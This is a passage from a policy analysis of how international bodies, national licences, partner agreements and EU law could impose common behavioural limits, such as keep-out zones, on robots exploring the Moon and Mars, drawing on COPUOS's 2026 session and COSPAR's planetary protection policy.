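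COPUOS can get technical help that its diplomats can't provide. After the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 fell on Canada in 1978, the General Assembly took until 1992 to adopt principles on nuclear power in space. COPUOS's scientific subcommittee then worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a more technical safety framework, published in 2009. A similar partnership could produce a framework for robot software, though probably not quickly.

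### The June 2026 session

The committee's session in June 2026 showed how easily consensus can fail. The UN cut the session from eight days to seven because it was short of money after some states had paid late or not at all. Delegations also disagreed about terminology. In February, the United States had rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and China and several others insisted on keeping the old term.

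The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) records the last day, when delegates approved procedural paragraphs and decisions one at a time and continued after the interpreters had left. There was no time to negotiate a summary of the remaining discussions, so the Italian chair offered to prepare one. The United States rejected the wording that was to accompany the summary, and Canada wanted to see the whole report before agreeing to it. Martinez writes that the committee failed to adopt its report by consensus.

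This left COPUOS and its two subcommittees without an agreed agenda for 2027. The United States had refused to agree to the 2027 schedule, while Russia had suggested reusing the current agenda. Members asked Italy to hold consultations and aim for agreement at the General Assembly in October 2026. The Assembly can settle such matters late in the year. It approved the Legal Subcommittee's 2026 agenda items in a resolution of 5 December 2025, according to Intersputnik, an intergovernmental satellite organisation.

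No state appears to have proposed an agenda item on AI. *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), a page by the committee's secretariat, UNOOSA, lists items on debris, space traffic, small satellites and space resources, but none on AI. According to the UN transcript, only Russia spoke when the subcommittee discussed proposals for new items in April 2026. Russia opposed adding any and wanted changes to the agenda to depend on talks about the funding crisis. Luxembourg mentioned AI at that session, but only as a tool that commercial projects use.

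COPUOS may instead take up limits on robots through its work on the Moon. UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists the papers for the June session, including one on a possible international mechanism for lunar activities, from the co-chairs of the committee's Action Team on Lunar Activities Consultation. Another, from the Outer Space Institute, is on "Notices to Lunar Missions". Such notices could include the coordinates of keep-out zones without anyone having to agree on a definition of AI.

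Such a narrow proposal would also be more likely to be accepted. One delegation told the Legal Subcommittee in April that new work must fit the committee's mandate, use its particular strengths and "deliver concrete benefits to space experts and practitioners" (United Nations transcript). A shared format for zones would meet those conditions more easily than a debate about machine ethics.

### A working group and a UN resolution

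The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) proposes a United Nations resolution on AI governance in space and a working group on the subject, which would fit most naturally within COPUOS. The institute is a global association of space lawyers, but the study is not its formal position. In the foreword, the institute's president, Kai-Uwe Schrogl, presents the study as a contribution by a study group. The group, led by Tuana Yazici, worked from April to December 2024.

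A working group would let states compare their licence conditions and hear from engineers about what software can check. But COPUOS would need consensus both to create the group and to adopt anything it wrote. In 2026 the International Institute of Space Law sent the Legal Subcommittee a paper on a different subject, the sharing of information about space activities (*IISL submits contribution on Article XI OST to UN COPUOS LSC 2026*, 2026).

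The General Assembly could avoid the consensus problem by voting on a resolution. Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution* reports that in 2021 one of the Assembly's committees voted 163 to 8, with nine abstentions, to set up a working group on responsible behaviour in space. Russia and China voted against it. The working group finished in 2023 without agreeing on a report. A majority could therefore start talks on robot software over the objections of major space powers, but it couldn't make those powers follow the outcome, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

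The study also suggests adding AI guidelines to the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities. That would mean reviving the code first. The European Union promoted it for years, but talks in New York in 2015 failed to produce an agreed text.

Civil aviation, which the study examines as a model, has a stronger mechanism. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote, so governments don't have to negotiate a new treaty whenever the technology changes. A state that does not follow a standard has to notify the organisation of the difference, which lets other states see who departs from it. A space version would need a treaty to create the body, and the states that would have to agree on that treaty could not agree on a report in June.

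### How COSPAR's policy comes to bind a mission

The planetary protection policy of COSPAR, a scientific committee, shows how a voluntary text can become binding without a new treaty. COSPAR's members are national scientific institutions and international scientific unions, and its planetary protection panel includes representatives of the American, Chinese and Russian space agencies. In 2017 COPUOS recognised the policy as a reference standard for spacefaring nations. This gave COSPAR some political legitimacy, but it still cannot fine anyone or stop a launch.

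The policy acquires legal force in stages:

1. COSPAR's panel recommends a change, and its governing bodies approve it.
2. A space agency turns the policy into requirements for its own projects.
3. The agency writes those requirements into its contracts, so a company building the drill has to meet them.
4. An official outside the project checks the evidence before launch.

When a company flies its own mission, a regulator has to take the agency's place and write the policy into a licence. The agency can still have some influence if the company wants something from it, such as an instrument or time on its antennas.

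A common standard would not bind a private mission if no space agency is its customer or partner and its regulator lacks the power or the will to act. The United States has long had this gap. Its aviation regulator reviews payloads before licensing a launch and can object if one would endanger the country's international obligations, but it has no authority over what a rover does on Mars. The government was still working on a solution in April 2026. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) lists an event the government held at the subcommittee that month on its plans for authorising new kinds of commercial space activity.

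Regulators can also miss something because nobody tells them. In 2019 a private Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for years without water. An American foundation had added them without telling the lander's operator, as the foundation's head later admitted. The tardigrades could not have multiplied on the Moon, and the rules for lunar missions were light, but the same omission on a Mars lander could be serious.

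COSPAR's model would suit limits on where robots may drive, because the scientists who judge whether a slope is wet already take part. It would be less suitable for rules on how a robot should treat an injured astronaut or another country's equipment. COSPAR would need roboticists, astronauts and lawyers to write those, and governments might reasonably ask who had chosen them. COSPAR can still help with the underlying information. The Open Lunar Foundation's *2026, LSC, COSPAR Highlights Open Lunar Partnership at COPUOS* (2026) describes the foundation's cooperation with COSPAR on the Lunar Ledger, a project for sharing information about lunar activities.

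### Licences and contracts

Engineers could write a common rule as an ISO standard in about three years. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating national bodies vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it, so a single country can't veto it, although it could at COPUOS. Engineers from the main space powers take part in ISO's space work, but many poorer countries can't afford to send people to the meetings, which makes the resulting standards somewhat less legitimate.

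British law already provides a way to make such a standard binding. Under the Outer Space Act 1986, a licence can require an operator to prevent the contamination of outer space and to avoid interfering with other people's activities. A regulator could add conditions requiring the operator to follow a named edition of the standard, pass its simulator test before launch and repeat the test after every relevant software update. It could then refuse or revoke the licence of an operator who did not meet these conditions.

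Contracts can work faster because a space agency can change what it buys without waiting for a legislature. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which the international study discusses, governments buying covered goods and services should, where appropriate, base their technical specifications on international standards if these exist. Publishing a standard could therefore give some public buyers a reason to use it. However, contracts have no effect on a company that pays for its own mission.

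A company could also avoid a demanding licence by moving to a more lenient country, since national rules differ greatly. Luxembourg told the Legal Subcommittee that its laws of 2017 and 2020 let it authorise and oversee private operators, according to the United Nations transcript. Singapore had founded its national space agency two weeks earlier and was still developing its legislation.

The most practical way to give a technical standard worldwide force seems to be for every state that hosts launches to the Moon or beyond to require the same test before lift-off. Fewer than ten states have hosted such launches, and other countries use their launch sites. The United Arab Emirates launched its Hope Mars orbiter from Japan, for example, and the Israeli lander left from Florida. If all the launch states required the test, a company would gain little by registering its rover elsewhere. The plan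 would still depend on the United States, China and Russia each adopting the requirement. A launch authority also has little power over software uploaded after launch, so the state that licenses the operator would have to supervise those updates.

### The Artemis Accords and the China-led lunar station

Partners can agree more quickly because they can leave out the states that disagree. The United States proposed the Artemis Accords in May 2020 and signed them with seven other countries that October. More than 60 states have joined. The accords are political commitments on civil exploration rather than a treaty. Signatories agree to protect historic sites, share scientific data and use "safety zones" to avoid interfering with one another's work. They also commit to using common technical standards and developing them where none exist, so they already have a basis for a shared format for keep-out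 zones.

The accords do not mention ethical constraints for robots, and a signatory that ignored the accords would not be taken to court. The real penalty would be losing a place in a programme it wants to join. That risk could influence a country hoping to put a rover on an American lander, but it would have little effect on the United States, which provides most of the landers.

China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. They announced their own project, the International Lunar Research Station, in 2021, and have recruited partners including Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt. If each group wrote its own rules for robots, two rovers near the lunar south pole could both obey their rules and still get in each other's way. One might stop whenever another vehicle came within 200 m, while the other might drive around any stationary vehicle at a distance of 20 m. The first would then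 stop each time the second drove by, and frequent passes could keep it from working for days.

Thailand and Senegal have joined both groups and could press for compatible data formats even if the leading powers would not negotiate directly. American law has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, so an intermediary may be useful.

A state can also sign the accords before it has ratified the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The Philippines, a party to two other UN space treaties, told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that it had recently signed the accords and was still working towards ratifying the Outer Space Treaty.

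### European law

The European Union is the only one of these bodies that can pass law directly binding companies in 27 countries. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, a little over three years after the European Commission proposed it, and sets duties such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Most of those duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

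The AI Act would probably impose few requirements on a Mars rover. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but not space exploration. It also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which might cover a rover. A commercial mining robot could not rely on that exemption, but the Act's main duties would apply only if the robot fell into one of the high-risk groups.

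EU lawmakers could add a requirement for robots on other worlds to the proposed EU Space Act or to technical standards that support it. The draft deals mainly with collisions, debris, cybersecurity and the environmental effects of satellites and launches. The Commission presented it in June 2025, with most obligations due to apply from 2030, and Belgium still described it as draft legislation at the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026.

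The act would also cover foreign companies that provide space services in the EU. Access to that market is a strong incentive for operators of communications satellites to comply, but not for American or Chinese rover operators that sell nothing in Europe. EU law also does not automatically govern ESA, a separate organisation whose members include non-EU countries such as Britain and Switzerland. Belgium's delegate seemed aware of the limits of regional rules, telling the subcommittee that common standards make no sense unless all nations share them.

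### Comparing the routes

| Route | Legitimacy | Technical skill | Speed | Reach over the main space powers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPUOS treaty or resolution | Highest, with 110 member states | Has to borrow it | Often a decade | All are members, and any one can block consensus | A treaty binds states that join; a resolution relies on persuasion |
| Policy on the COSPAR model | Scientific, with some UN endorsement | High on contamination, low on software | Months to a few years | All take part | Through agencies and licences |
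| Technical standard | Moderate; poorer states often absent | High | About three years | All can take part, and each decides whether to adopt it | Strong once a licence or contract requires it |
| Agreements among partners | Limited to those who join | Depends on the lead agencies | Possibly months | One group or the other | Loss of access to the programme |
| EU law | High within the EU | Can draw on European standards | Three years or more | Weak outside Europe | Strong within the EU |

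A technical standard backed by launch and operating licences does best overall, because other bodies can help with its two weakest points. COSPAR could define the zones that protect possible life, so that engineers wouldn't have to decide where microbes might live. COPUOS could later endorse the standard, as it did with COSPAR's policy, and states that missed the drafting would have a chance to object then. If states waited for COPUOS to write the text itself, the next generation of rovers would probably launch without a standard.

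### The case for one worldwide standard

States share the Moon and Mars, and one careless mission can spoil a place for all of them, so it matters how many missions a standard covers. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten missions visit the same region. Nine follow a strict standard that gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating it, and the tenth follows a lax one that gives it a 1 in 100 chance. The chance that at least one mission contaminates the region is about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth. Making the other nine ten times safer would reduce the total only to about 1%, while persuading the tenth to adopt the strict standard would reduce it to 0.1%.

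By the same arithmetic, a worldwide standard is worth having only if states don't have to weaken the limit too much to reach agreement. If the tenth state joined only after everyone weakened the limit to 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1%, hardly better than before. At 1 in 500 it would be about 2%, and the nine careful states would do better to keep their own standard and leave the tenth outside. Letting states set stricter limits for their own missions would help, because the common standard would then be a minimum.

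Countries have more reason to agree before missions leave when the harm can't be undone. If two countries disagree about radio frequencies, they can fix the interference later, but nobody can remove a microbe that has spread through an aquifer. A single standard would spread any mistake it contains to every robot, but this matters less for contamination, where one mistake may be enough to do the damage. Using several standards also makes it more likely that at least one contains a serious error. If the chance is 10% for each standard, it is 27% for three independent standards together.

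### The case against it

Rules written too early can lock in the wrong method. Onboard software is changing quickly, few robots have yet made morally important choices, and detailed rules for today's planning software might need rewriting before the first mission to follow them has landed. These are good reasons not to standardise the design of the software, or to set a worldwide miss rate for life detectors that nobody can test on Martian life. They are much weaker reasons not to standardise behaviour, because a ban on entering a marked area can apply to a rover whether a neural network or a hand-written rule chooses its route.

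Secrecy is a more practical obstacle, because space navigation software often has military uses and exporters may need government permission before showing it to foreigners. The international study devotes 46 pages to export controls. A company may also refuse to reveal where it expects to find ice. A standard could avoid much of this by having each country's own testers check what the robot does instead of inspecting its code. However, a state could pass its own rover without running the test properly. Publishing the invented test maps and the rover's paths after each trial would let others repeat the analysis without seeing the planning software.

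A harder problem is that states can use keep-out zones to exclude rivals. Suppose a state puts a small heat sensor in an icy crater and publishes a protective circle with a radius of 2 km. If every robot had to obey every published zone, one instrument would close off more than 12 square kilometres to everyone else. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory, but the software would still enforce the claim, most reliably against states that followed the standard.

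The Artemis Accords already say that safety zones should be temporary and should suit the operation they protect, but the signatories decide for themselves what that means. A worldwide standard could separate the duty to obey a zone from the right to create one by requiring robots to obey only zones that had passed a joint review, with published evidence and an expiry date. Rivals might never agree on a body to review zones around ice or equipment. Zones that protect possible life would be an easier place to start, because the rivals' agencies already discuss such places on COSPAR's panel, and because a state that marked out a habitat would have to keep its own robots out too.
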